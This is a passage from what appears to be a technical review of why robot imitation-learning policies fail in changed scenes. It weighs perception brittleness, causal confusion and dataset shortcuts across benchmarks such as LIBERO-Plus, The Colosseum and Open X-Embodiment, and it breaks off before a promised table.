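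These success rates combine handling errors with errors about where to take the cup, so they are weaker evidence about goals than the headline result suggests. Although the cup always started in the same place, the behaviour-cloning robot failed to pick it up in 48% of trials, compared with 15% for CIVIL. CIVIL was also better at releasing the cup without knocking it over. Much of the improvement was therefore in handling. Behaviour cloning did sometimes carry the cup to the wrong location, which is closer to a wrong goal.

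Gaze is a cheaper signal, since people look at things anyway. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, record where an expert looks during each demonstration and turn the gaze points into a soft mask over the image. The mask includes slightly earlier and later glances, with less weight, because people remember what they have just seen and look ahead to what they will need. Training then minimises

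L = L_BC + λ L_GP

where L_BC is the usual imitation loss, L_GP is the squared difference between the gaze mask and a map of where the network's image encoder is most active, and λ sets the balance. The gaze recordings are needed only for training.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this on 15 Atari games and a driving simulator. In one version of the games, the screen displayed the player's previous action, which can lead a policy to repeat that action and ignore the game. On these games, GABRIL scored on average 27.1% above behaviour cloning, compared with 17.9% for the best rival method. Without the indicator, GABRIL scored 13.0% above behaviour cloning, as did one rival. In driving, its improvement was 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. The researchers did not test a robot arm. They warn that gaze may be difficult to record in open settings, and that their method does not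 address confusion over time, such as a policy that copies its own past actions.

Gaze and tags both indicate a place in the image, so they can direct the robot's attention to the red mug and away from the bowl. This helps prevent it from learning "the thing near the bowl" as the rule. But the mug's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so looking at the mug or tagging it doesn't show which of the two made it the right object. To separate them, the teacher has to vary the colour or say something about it.

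### Asking about the demonstrations themselves

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method that also asks users questions, but derives them from the demonstrations before any failure has occurred. In the paper's example, a person teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup across a table. The cup stays upright in every demonstration, but its distance from a laptop varies. Either the person does not care how close the cup gets to the laptop, or keeping the cup level took all their attention.

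Their method, ASQ, belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and then chooses movements that score well on it. They model the probability of a demonstrated path τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

where φᵢ(τ) is the value of feature i along the path, such as closeness to the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect that care. Since β and θ multiply, a zero in either produces the same demonstrations. No amount of analysis can then separate indifference from inattention, and the robot has to ask.

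ASQ computes how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrators who either optimise the feature or ignore it. It treats low variation as a sign that the person was controlling the feature. If a feature varies widely, the robot produces a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests new demonstrations with that feature in mind. Reward learning then weights the new demonstrations more heavily than the old ones for that feature.

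Twelve people tried three versions of the request with a real Franka arm. The robot either asked for more demonstrations without guidance, acted out what it had learned before asking, or named the feature it was uncertain about. After the robot learned from the new demonstrations, its normalised reward rose by 0.021 with the explanation, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the acted-out run. Watching the robot was no more useful than no guidance, which agrees with Peng and colleagues' pilot. The differences are statistically clear but small. The explanation always named the correct feature by design, so this part of the study did not test ASQ's ability to find it. As in the DFA study, the experimenters told participants which objectives to care about.

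ASQ has a more basic limitation for goal misgeneralization. In the 50 red-mug recordings, neither the target's colour nor its position varies, so ASQ would treat both as things the person cared about, and the robot would have no reason to ask about either. Merker and colleagues recognise that a feature may stay constant only because the training setup never varied it, but their detector relies solely on variation. DFA would do better here because it changes the scene and tests how the policy responds.

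### Diagnosis without a user

Every question takes the user's time, so Merker and colleagues had a language model answer some of them. They added four irrelevant objects to their simulated table, including an apple and a fork, and asked GPT-5.2 which features a typical human would consider necessary for doing the task safely and well. ASQ then ignored the other features, and it matched or beat random questioning in every condition. The project page of Peng and colleagues lists related papers on language-guided abstraction, which uses language to help determine which features of a scene the robot represents. One of these papers also takes the user's preferences into account.

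A language model can plausibly identify a fork on the table as irrelevant to carrying coffee. For the blue mug, it can only predict what most people would want, whereas Peng and colleagues argue for asking users because some want something different. Such a filter is therefore better suited to excluding obviously irrelevant features than to settling contested ones.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, do not involve the user. Their tool, MIND, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a policy's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They interpret these features by relating them to the robot's position, movement and surroundings, and by changing them to see how the robot's actions respond. MIND learns from successful and failed runs how the features behave as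 a failure develops. It then monitors new runs, raises an alarm when the pattern deviates, and describes the problem using the features that changed most. Ahmed and colleagues report that this helps to detect and explain failures in simulation and on a physical robot.

MIND requires access to the policy's internals, whereas DFA requires a feature list, an image editor and an extra demonstration. MIND still depends on the user's judgement, because somebody must first sort the example runs into successes and failures. If those labels count fetching any mug as a success, MIND has no basis for raising an alarm when the robot fetches the flatmate's mug.

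## The view that vision fails when the scene changes

Peng and colleagues' search procedure cannot distinguish a robot that pursues red things from one whose vision never learned to pick out a blue mug. Poor vision could account for many failures that look like wrong goals. For example, a new tablecloth or a bumped camera can change the image features that the policy receives, causing the gripper to close beside the mug. This account explains such failures without reference to goals and suggests fixing them by making the robot's vision more robust.

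Robot policies are likely to be brittle in this way. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) write in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* that ordinary vision models cope with many such changes, while robot policies lag because they train on smaller and less varied datasets. Robotics researchers design the scenes they record in, so their data often lacks everyday variety such as different backgrounds.

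### Changing one thing at a time

To measure brittleness, researchers change a single factor of variation, hold everything else fixed and see how far success falls. Xie and colleagues call the drop the generalization gap. For a factor F it is

gap(F) = P_T − P_F

where P_T is the success rate in the training conditions and P_F is the rate after F changes. If the mug robot succeeds in 48 of 50 attempts on its usual table and in 25 of 50 on a new tablecloth, the gap for table texture is 96% − 50%, or 46 points.

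Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, spell out the assumption behind the method. With x for the policy's input and y for the action, they require

p(x_test) ≠ p(x_train), while p(y_test | x_test) = p(y_train | x_train)

Statisticians call a change in the scene covariate shift if the right action for a given input stays the same. Under that assumption, it is natural to blame a drop in success on perception. But the assumption does not fit every factor that Pumacay and colleagues vary. A heavier object needs a different force, and Gao and colleagues class a change in an object's size or shape as altering both the image and the correct action.

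### Early measurements, 2023 and 2024

Xie and colleagues built Factor World, a set of 19 simulated manipulation tasks with 11 adjustable factors. The factors are the lighting; the texture, size, shape and starting position of objects; the textures of the table and floor; the positions of the camera and table; the arm's starting pose; and the presence of distractors (objects irrelevant to the task). They measured gaps for seven factors on three tasks, with 100 new values of the factor in each test.

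They also tested a real one-armed mobile robot. Its policy had learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations, and its task was to pick up a named object, such as a Pepsi can, from among others on a cabinet top.

| Change on the real robot | Success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | – |
| New background | 88.9% | 2.8 |
| New lighting | 83.3% | 8.4 |
| New distractors | 80.6% | 11.1 |
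| New table texture | 52.8% | 38.9 |
| New camera angle | 45.8% | 45.9 |

The experimenters used the same patterned paper for backgrounds and tables. The paper hardly mattered behind the workspace, but it lowered performance by almost 39 points when placed under the objects. Xie and colleagues explain the largest drop by the camera having kept one angle throughout the training data.

They describe the order of difficulty as consistent between simulation and the real robot, with backgrounds, distractors and lighting easier than table textures and camera positions. Within the easier group, however, new backgrounds were the mildest change on the real robot but did more harm than distractors or lighting in simulation, possibly because the real dataset already contained many backgrounds. The order therefore reflects the training data as well as the factors themselves. In Factor World, the largest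 gap shrank from 0.4 to less than 0.1 as the number of training environments rose from 5 to 100.

That result fits the vision view, as does the effect of random cropping, in which the program trims each training image differently. Cropping doesn't change the task, yet it helped the real robot handle new camera angles and, to the researchers' surprise, new table textures. The benefit of varied training scenes is weaker evidence, because variety would also help a policy that had learned the wrong goal, by distinguishing between goals that had matched in training, such as "the mug" and "the red thing".

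The Colosseum, a benchmark by Pumacay and colleagues, has 20 simulated tasks and 14 factors that can be varied. Six are the colour, texture and size of the object the robot handles and of the object that receives it, such as a wine rack. Another six are features of the surroundings, including lighting, distractors and camera pose, and the last two are friction and mass. Participants in the benchmark's challenge train on 100 demonstrations per task with none of these factors altered.

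Across five policies, success fell by 30 to 50% depending on the factor, and by more than 75% when several factors changed at once. Distractors, the target's colour and lighting reduced success the most. Two of those three were among the mild changes in Xie and colleagues' study, which further suggests that no fixed ranking of factors holds for all policies and datasets. Policies that reason about the scene in 3D were more robust than those using 2D images. Pumacay and colleagues rebuilt four tasks with 3D-printed objects and a real arm, and the drops in simulation correlated moderately with the real ones (R² = 0.614).

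A drop in performance when the target changes colour is weaker evidence for the view that vision fails, because a policy that had learned to look for the old colour would also do worse.

### Sorting changes by what they demand

Gao and colleagues' taxonomy, ★-Gen, allows a more exact statement of the vision view. It classes changes to the image as visual, changes to the instruction as semantic, and changes to the correct action as behavioural. Alone or combined, these labels make seven categories, which are divided into 22 narrower axes, such as viewpoint or rephrasing, and then into individual factors. Gao and colleagues consider the seven categories complete for policies of this kind, but acknowledge that the axes are a matter of judgement.

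If most failures came from vision, purely visual changes should do about as much harm as other changes. Gao and colleagues tested this on a real robot at a kitchen sink with three open VLAs: OpenVLA, the smaller MiniVLA, and an independent reimplementation of π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. They ran 885 trials over four basic tasks and 55 altered versions. Each starting scene served two tasks, such as putting either a carrot or a knife on a plate, so a policy could not work out its task from the image.

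Except when the viewpoint changed, the policies generally coped better with purely visual changes than with changes that called for new behaviour. They also did badly when the instruction changed, for example from "carrot" to "the orange object". Gao and colleagues suggest that pretraining on internet images and text gives policies robust vision more readily than new behaviour, and they advise researchers to give purely visual changes other than viewpoint a lower priority. Each model had five trials per condition, so the results for any single change are rough, but the pattern across categories is hard to reconcile with vision being the main cause of failure.

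Models that handled one visual change well tended to handle others well (average correlation 0.84), but performance on one category of change was almost uncorrelated with performance on another (0.02). More robot data raised OpenVLA's average success from 22% to 48% on changes that alter both image and action, but did not significantly improve its success on viewpoint changes.

### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO

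*LIBERO-Plus* runs this kind of test in simulation on a much larger scale, with 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO's 40 tasks. The table gives its results for OpenVLA-OFT, the model that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned to 97.1% on the unaltered tasks. The last column gives results for π0.5 on the same benchmark, from *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026).

| Kind of change | What varies | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
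|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Textures of the room and work surface | 93.3% | 95.8% |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 88.7% | 96.8% |
| Wording | The instruction's phrasing | 79.5% | 86.0% |
| Sensor noise | Blur, fog, distortion | 75.8% | 87.1% |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 74.2% | 86.5% |
| Camera | Distance, position, angle | 56.4% | 70.6% |
| Starting state | The arm's initial joint angles | 31.9% | 75.1% |

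These results do not estimate how often an everyday change would cause failure. The benchmark's developers removed candidate tasks that all or most of the models they tried could solve, which left harder ones. *LIBERO-Plus* also calls its changes modest, although some double the camera's distance from the scene or swing the camera 15 to 75 degrees around it.

The camera results are the strongest evidence that vision fails when the scene changes. OpenVLA-OFT uses a second camera on the robot's wrist, and a version without it scored only 10.4% under camera changes. The wrist camera also seems to explain why lighting matters so little. When the experimenters blacked out the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials, but they almost always failed when both cameras were black.

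Further training with varied scenes raised a related version of OpenVLA-OFT from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes. But the new training cameras differed from the test cameras by only 5 degrees, so the gain may not extend to unfamiliar viewpoints. The same training helped much less with changed starting states (21.7% to 30.3%), which the new data did not vary.

OpenVLA-OFT was weakest when the arm's starting state changed. The mug's position, lighting and colour stay the same, but the arm begins somewhere else and must take another route, so the problem is not mainly one of appearance. *LIBERO-Plus* attributes the failure to weak reasoning about the arm's own movement.

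The layout tests also count against a purely visual account. Five of the models lost little when the experimenters added unfamiliar objects, but success dropped sharply when the experimenters moved the target, even though it was still in plain view. *LIBERO-Plus* concludes that the models had learned the targets' positions more than their appearance. If so, the models would be following the "thing on the left" rule from the red-mug example or repeating a memorised movement, which is how *LIBERO-PRO* interprets similar failures.

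The score for changed wording, 79.5% overall, varied widely by suite. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on LIBERO-Object and 53.2% on LIBERO-Goal. Some of the new instructions were quite demanding, and one called a plate "the flat surface used for holding food". Fang and colleagues' test without instructions showed that the model barely needs the words on LIBERO-Object, so only the LIBERO-Goal score is informative about how well it understands language.

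### When two things change at once

If each factor harmed vision separately, engineers could study and repair the factors one by one. Xie and colleagues thought this was broadly possible. They compared success under two changes, A and B, with success under the harder of the two:

( P_AB − min(P_A, P_B) ) / min(P_A, P_B)

A value of zero means the milder change added no further harm. For 16 of the 21 pairs in Factor World, the value was between −6% and +6%. On the real robot, success was 52.8% with new table textures alone and 50.0% when new distractors were added.

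*LIBERO-Plus* tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each combination. The model succeeded in 57.3% of trials with a changed camera and 39.1% with a changed starting state, but only 19.1% with both. By Xie and colleagues' measure, that is 51% worse than the harder change alone. By the same measure, all 15 pairs in *LIBERO-Plus* were between 18% and 51% worse than the harder change alone. *The Colosseum* also found that combined changes reduced success far more than single ones.

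The results may disagree because the training data differed. Xie and colleagues trained their simulated policies on several values of every factor, whereas OpenVLA-OFT was trained only on the standard scenes. Either way, a policy that succeeds when any one factor changes may still fail in a kitchen where the light, the table and the camera are all new.

### Robust vision without robust language

Wang and colleagues asked whether one general kind of robustness explains these scores. They ran six released models on ordinary LIBERO, on the six non-language changes in *LIBERO-Plus*, and on LIBERO-Para, a separate set of instructions that reword each task without changing its meaning. Four of the models are VLAs, and the other two also use learned video prediction.

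The six models scored almost the same on ordinary LIBERO, from 96.5% to 98.1%. Their averages ranged from 70.7% to 85.3% under changed scenes and from 51.2% to 82.2% under reworded instructions. The models' rankings on these two tests were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.09, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. For example, π0.5 came first on changed scenes but fourth on reworded instructions, while UnifoLM-VLA-0, from the robot maker Unitree, came third on changed scenes and first on reworded instructions.

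This result casts doubt on the idea that more robust vision will make robots reliable in general, but the figure is fragile. It rests on six models, and Wang and colleagues consider only three of their runs close enough to the official procedure for strict comparison. Among those three, the rankings differ only in that π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 swap first and second place. The choice of language test also matters, since Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.60 between LIBERO-Para and the rewording test in *LIBERO-Plus*, although both are meant to measure sensitivity to wording.

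Vision still accounts for many of the failures in 2026. Averaged over the six models, success was 95.4% under changed lighting but 58.3% under changed cameras. Success was almost as low under changed starting states, at 60.4%.

### What a success rate leaves out

The mug robot failed in 25 of 50 attempts on the new tablecloth. The gripper might have closed a centimetre beside the mug, the arm might have stopped halfway, or the robot might have lifted the red bowl cleanly. The generalization gap is 46 points whichever of these happened. Near misses would support the vision view. Clean lifts of the bowl would suggest a wrong goal, though a robot with poor vision can also mistake a bowl for a mug. A stalled arm is compatible with almost any explanation.

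To tell these cases apart, the engineer would need to record for each failed attempt:

- where every object stood, and where the gripper first closed;
- which object the gripper touched first, if any;
- whether the arm was still moving when time ran out;
- what happened on a repeat with the wrongly chosen object in a new place.

A simulator already tracks all the positions, so the first three records would be easy to collect. The test for a wrong goal also requires the repeat, which takes extra trials.

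Xie and colleagues report success rates, even where the choice of object is central to the question. They compared two policies trained on equal numbers of demonstrations. The policy trained only on data from the same kind of setting as the tests succeeded in 75.0% of trials with new distractors, while the one trained on a mixture with fewer picking demonstrations succeeded in 44.4%. The weaker policy may have fumbled the right can or picked up the wrong one, and both errors lower the success rate equally.

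The Colosseum's leaderboard ranks policies by their percentage change in success. Gao and colleagues also scored success in their sink experiments, where a human evaluator ended a run early if the robot reached a dangerous or irrecoverable state. In a second study, with two-armed robots, they scored progress through the task, which better shows how far the robot got but not which object it went for.

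Wang and colleagues write that aggregate success rates do not show why an episode failed, and they decline to label failures as errors of perception, planning or control without examining individual runs. They do not quite follow this practice when they attribute one model's low score on reworded instructions to a "language-grounding bottleneck".

*LIBERO-Plus* comes closest to providing the missing record, with captioned pictures of individual failures. Several show the arm misjudging the target's position after a camera move, a new shadow or added blur, as the vision view predicts. Others show it going for the wrong object. With extra objects on the table, the model mistakes a nearby object for the plate, and when the instruction mentions a dark-coloured dish, it heads for the cookies. In another failure, the arm doesn't rotate and hits a distractor. The captions are the researchers' interpretations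 and come without counts, so they cannot show whether misjudged positions or wrong objects make up most of the 68% of starting-state trials that OpenVLA-OFT failed.

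## The view that demonstrations teach a false cause

In causal confusion, a policy learns to act on something that accompanied the expert's action without causing it. On this view, a robot that fails on a new tablecloth may perceive the scene correctly but have learned to base its actions on the old tablecloth.

### When more information makes imitation worse

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) first stated the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, using the example of a car. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but the dashboard is masked for one of them. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network that sees the dashboard can fit the recordings by braking when the light is on. Its training loss is low, but it drives badly on the road because the light only comes on after someone has braked. The other network has to attend to pedestrians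 on the road, and it drives well.

In ordinary supervised learning, the first network's rule would still work, because the light and the braking would also occur together in the test data. An imitator's actions determine what it sees next, so they break this correlation.

In their main experiment, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the policy's input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. Comparison policies with the same architecture and demonstrations, but without the previous action, approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, such a policy predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than the comparison policy but played worse,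 so a developer who relied on held-out loss would have chosen the worse player.

De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in earlier work on driving in a video game. A policy that also received the car's past positions fitted held-out recordings better than one without them, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. They call this strong evidence of causal confusion, although the comparison does not show what in the history misled the policy.

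A robot policy that sees only the latest image has less access to its own past actions. But the image still contains bowls, tablecloths and walls that happened to appear with the task in the demonstrations.

### Why correlated objects leave the policy undetermined

Dai and colleagues, whose CIVIL method has people mark the relevant features, explain the problem with a linear model. Their argument is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose the gripper must move to a mug x centimetres from the left edge of the table. In every demonstration a bowl stands directly behind the mug, at y centimetres, so x = y. A linear policy outputs the gripper's position as

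u = w₁x + w₂y

The person follows the mug, so the true weights are (1, 0). But with x = y the output is (w₁ + w₂)x, and any two weights that add up to 1 reproduce every demonstration exactly. The weights differ only when the bowl moves:

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output in training (mug 20, bowl 20) | Output in the test (mug 20, bowl 50) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 20 | 20 | 0 cm |
| (0, 1) | 20 | 50 | 30 cm |
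| (½, ½) | 20 | 35 | 15 cm |

In general, the learned weights are Ŵ = W* + V, where W* are the true weights and V is any vector in the null space of the training inputs, meaning that the inputs multiply it to zero. Here V = a(−1, 1) for any number a, so the error is a(y − x). It is zero while the bowl stays behind the mug and grows as the two move apart.

The weights in the third row, (½, ½), are the smallest that fit, and the standard least-squares formula returns them. With these weights, the gripper closes on empty space between the two objects. An observer would probably misdiagnose this as a perception or control error, although the policy had the exact position of both objects.

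Dai and colleagues write that any non-zero correlation between the inputs leaves the weights undetermined, but this is true only if the inputs have an exact linear relation. Without noise, a single demonstration with the bowl somewhere else would fix the weights at (1, 0). This isn't guaranteed for neural networks that learn from noisy recordings, and at least one real robot appears to have relied on a cue that some of its demonstrations contradicted.

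### A robot that chose its motion by the background

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, planted a false cue in a task they call Bookshelf. A real Franka arm must take a target book from a shelf. If the book stands alone, a horizontal pull is enough. If another book lies on top, the arm must pull vertically so that the upper book does not fall. The 120 demonstrations contain 60 of each motion, but the backgrounds are uneven:

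| Target book | Background | Motion | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Under another book | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Under another book | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

The rule "pull vertically if there is a book on top" fits all 120 demonstrations, while "pull horizontally if the background is white" fits only 100. Unlike the data for the mug and the bowl, these favour the correct rule.

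The experimenters then tested the policy against the white background, with small changes to the number and position of the other books. It succeeded in 44% of 25 runs. It often pulled the target book horizontally although another book lay on top, and the top book fell. The arm went to the right book but used the wrong motion. Learning a false cause can affect how a robot does a task as well as which object it chooses.

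The evidence that the background determined which motion the robot made is indirect, because every test run kept the white background. It consists of the planted correlation, the kind of failure, and the improvement after the experimenters rebalanced the data. Testing the same shelf against both backgrounds would have given more direct evidence.

The rebalancing came from CUPID, a tool that traces successes and failures to particular demonstrations. It runs the trained policy a few times and marks each run R = +1 for success or −1 for failure. It then scores each demonstration ξ by

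influence(ξ) = average over runs τ of [ R(τ)/H × Σ Σ A( (s′, a′), (s, a) ) ]

The sums cover every moment (s′, a′) of the run and every moment (s, a) of the demonstration, and H is the length of a run. The term A estimates, without retraining, how much giving the recorded moment more weight would raise the probability of the action the robot took. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed runs therefore gets a low score. After CUPID removed the lowest-scoring half of the data, including many horizontal pulls against white, a new policy succeeded in 84% of its 25 runs.

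A rival tool, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish images of successful and failed runs, then keeps the demonstrations that resemble the successes. On the bookshelf task, it appeared to treat the stacked book as the cause of failure. If the robot mostly succeeds when the target stands alone and fails when a book lies on top, the stacked book distinguishes the two sets of images. Filtering on that basis discards demonstrations of the correct vertical pull and strengthens the policy's reliance on the false cue. Agia and colleagues built their own version of Demo-SCORE and gave it only 25 runs, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Tools that rank demonstrations by how smooth or predictable they are hardly helped either, because they ranked the simpler horizontal pull higher.

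*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents CUPID as a complement to failure detectors, which reveal little about why a policy fails. CUPID explains this only in part, because it identifies the influential demonstrations but a person still has to work out what they have in common and decide how many to remove. It also needs demonstrations that break the correlation, as the 20 vertical pulls against white did in the repair. Since none of the red-mug recordings breaks the correlation, no subset of them would help.

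Agia and colleagues did not test a VLA on the bookshelf task. On two other tasks, π0 performed much better when fine-tuned on the demonstrations CUPID selected than on the uncurated data, which suggests that broad pretraining alone does not teach a policy to ignore unhelpful demonstrations.

### Searching for the features that matter

De Haan and colleagues proposed to find the true causes by experiment. They train one network with a random subset of its input features switched off at each step, and include the on-off pattern, or mask, as an input. Each mask then gives a different policy. To choose among them, they either ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies choose different actions, or run the policies and favour masks that earn more reward. On the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to select the correct features. In two of the three games, trial runs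 recovered the performance lost to the added cue, while asking the expert was ineffective. The method works best when each input represents one property of the scene. De Haan and colleagues got worse results when they mixed the inputs of one task together.

That requirement is hard to meet with camera images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that the method does not need it. They prove that the true rule from observations to actions remains well defined even if the features influence one another. Their system, Causal-ACT, adds masks to ACT, a policy that outputs chunks of actions. In their simulated task, one arm picks up a red cube and passes it to another. Six irrelevant cubes always lay in the same places during training, and the experimenters removed them for the test. Each figure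 below averages three trained policies with 50 attempts each.

| Policy, tested without the extra cubes | Touched the red cube | Lifted it | Handed it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 87% | 54% | 23% |
| Causal-ACT, chosen mask | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 91% | 82% | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, all features on | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| ACT trained with one to six extra cubes, varied in colour and place | 100% | 98% | 91% |

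Removing the six cubes, which had no part in the task, cut ACT's handover completion rate from 89% to 23%, while Causal-ACT's fell only from 96% to 82%. But plain ACT still touched the red cube in 87% of attempts, almost exactly as often as Causal-ACT. Removing the cubes mostly disrupted the lift and the handover, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that a false cause sends the arm to the wrong object.

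A random mask alone raised the handover rate from 23% to 48%. So some of the gain comes from training with features switched off at random, which would make any policy less dependent on a single cue, and the rest comes from the search for causes. That search was also small. The mask has 153,600 entries, and Chen and colleagues tried 50 rounds of masks, conceding that trying every mask is infeasible. Their proof shows that a correct rule exists, but not that such a short search will find it.

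Trial runs can expose a false cue only if the cue is unreliable during those runs. The six cubes never move in the training scene, so a mask that relies on them could still earn full reward there. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the cubes were present during their search. If the cubes were absent, the method had access to the test condition.

Training on varied scenes did slightly better than Causal-ACT, at 91%, but only when those scenes resembled the test. When the extra cubes varied in colour and position but there were always six, the handover rate was only 34%. Causal-ACT's main practical advantage is that it needs no new demonstrations.

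Engineers can also specify in advance what is irrelevant, as Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) did in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*. In the method they studied, a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the robot's images from the expert's, and the robot earns reward for images that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. As the robot improves, the useful differences shrink, and the discriminator starts to rely on irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the gripper or the positions of spare blocks. The false cue is then part of the reward itself, so the phrase "wrong goal" fits this case more literally than it fits a policy that copies actions. Their remedy uses the first frames of each run, before work on the task has begun. Any difference between the expert's early frames and the robot's must be irrelevant, so they penalise the discriminator for telling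 them apart. With this change, simulated arms learned to lift and stack blocks among distractors, where the ordinary method failed.

### Evidence beyond simulation

Methods that search for causes have little support from experiments on physical robots. De Haan and colleagues say they tested their remedy in synthetic settings simpler than the real cases, and Chen and colleagues leave real-world tasks to future work. The results on real robot arms come from methods that don't search for causes. In CIVIL a person supplies the causes, and CUPID changes the data without identifying the misleading cue. The experimenters planted the correlations in these tests themselves, so the results show that false causes can mislead a robot but not how often they do so in ordinary data.

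*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) says the work on spurious correlations that began with de Haan and colleagues offers "heuristic or environment-specific solutions". *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026), on self-driving cars, objects that existing methods identify false cues from learned features or a preset list, with no outside standard for what counts as a cause. Its tool bases that standard on physics and geometry. A similar standard could rule out the colour of a wall as a reason to pull a book sideways.

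## False task cues in pooled multi-robot data

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, told three general-purpose robot policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead. The policies' training data includes both tasks, but the spoon task comes from the Bridge dataset and the Coke task occurs only in the RT-1 dataset. The simulator, SIMPLER, imitates the settings of both datasets, so the policies probably performed an RT-1 task because the setting resembled RT-1.

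This cue can arise without anyone planting it whenever developers merge datasets that different laboratories recorded, whereas the researchers in the bookshelf experiment planted the misleading background themselves.

### Open X-Embodiment

Open X-Embodiment is a public collection of more than a million recorded robot runs, made up of many sub-datasets that separate teams collected with their own robots, rooms and cameras. Xing and colleagues describe it as the largest open-source dataset for pretraining general-purpose policies. They analysed 27 sub-datasets that developers had picked for quality and used to train OpenVLA, π0 and other models.

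Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks in these sub-datasets occur in more than one of them, and about 4% of the possible pairs of sub-datasets share any task. Most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. A policy can therefore rule out nearly every task in the rest of the collection just by learning to recognise the laboratory from its table, wall or camera angle.

The same problem can occur inside one laboratory's data. In a sub-dataset from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved around the room, and these changes happened to coincide with different tasks. Another, from Carnegie Mellon, consists of separate scenes that each have their own tasks. The lighting occasionally changes in the Language Table sub-dataset, but these changes are unrelated to the task, so they create no false cue.

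### Measuring diversity and disparity

To measure how varied each sub-dataset is, Xing and colleagues passed the first camera image of every run through two pretrained vision networks and combined the outputs into one list of numbers, scaled to length 1. For two such lists a and b, their measure is

diversity = 1 / average over pairs (a, b) from one sub-dataset of exp( −t ‖a − b‖² )

The exponential equals 1 for identical images and approaches 0 for very different ones. The constant t sets how similar two images must be to count as a near match, and the main comparison uses t = 20. If a sub-dataset contained k equally common scenes, each looking the same in every run and very unlike the others, two randomly chosen images would match with probability 1/k and the diversity would be about k. The measure is therefore roughly a count of distinct scenes.

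Disparity applies the same formula across sub-datasets. With m of them, it is

disparity = m(m − 1) / sum over i ≠ j of the average of exp( −t ‖a − b‖² ), with a from sub-dataset i and b from sub-dataset j

Xing and colleagues measure fragmentation, the degree to which a pooled dataset splits into isolated groups, by dividing disparity by diversity. If two sub-datasets contained the same k scenes in equal shares, their disparity would be about k and the ratio would be 1. If they had no similar scenes, the ratio would be far higher.

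They compared the robot data with collections of web images such as ImageNet and COCO. Every robot sub-dataset was markedly less diverse, and even DROID, a recent one designed for variety, fell short by several orders of magnitude. Disparity depended on t. At low values, where even loosely similar images count as related, the robot sub-datasets seemed closer to one another than the web collections did, because nearly all show indoor tabletops. At high values, where only near matches count, they were farther apart, because almost no image in one sub-dataset closely resembles an image in another.

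These figures show that robot data is, unsurprisingly, less varied than photographs of animals, streets and food, but they do not show how much variety a manipulation policy needs. Xing and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not measure variety in task-relevant factors such as object positions, because nobody has labelled these factors at that scale.

### How much the setting reveals about the task

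Xing and colleagues use information theory to explain why narrow, separate sub-datasets encourage shortcuts. Let u stand for the task-relevant factors, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v for the task-irrelevant ones, such as camera angle and background. The entropy H(u) is the average uncertainty about u in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits by which knowing v reduces the uncertainty about u. Dividing it by the average of the two entropies gives a score between 0 and 1:

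normalized mutual information = 2 I(u, v) / ( H(u) + H(v) )

At 0, the setting reveals nothing about the task. At 1, each determines the other.

Suppose developers merge two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no settings, and suppose that within each one, task and setting vary independently. The score then follows in four steps:

1. To identify a task in the merged data, one must know which sub-dataset it belongs to, which takes 1 bit, and then which task it is within that sub-dataset. So H(u) = 1 + ½[ H(u₁) + H(u₂) ], where u₁ and u₂ are the tasks in the two sub-datasets.
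2. In the same way, H(v) = 1 + ½[ H(v₁) + H(v₂) ].
3. A setting occurs in only one sub-dataset, so it reveals which sub-dataset the run came from. That is worth 1 bit about the task. Within the sub-dataset, the setting reveals nothing more, because the two are independent. So I(u, v) = 1.
4. Writing C for H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), the score is 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

The table works this out for sub-datasets whose tasks and settings are equally common.

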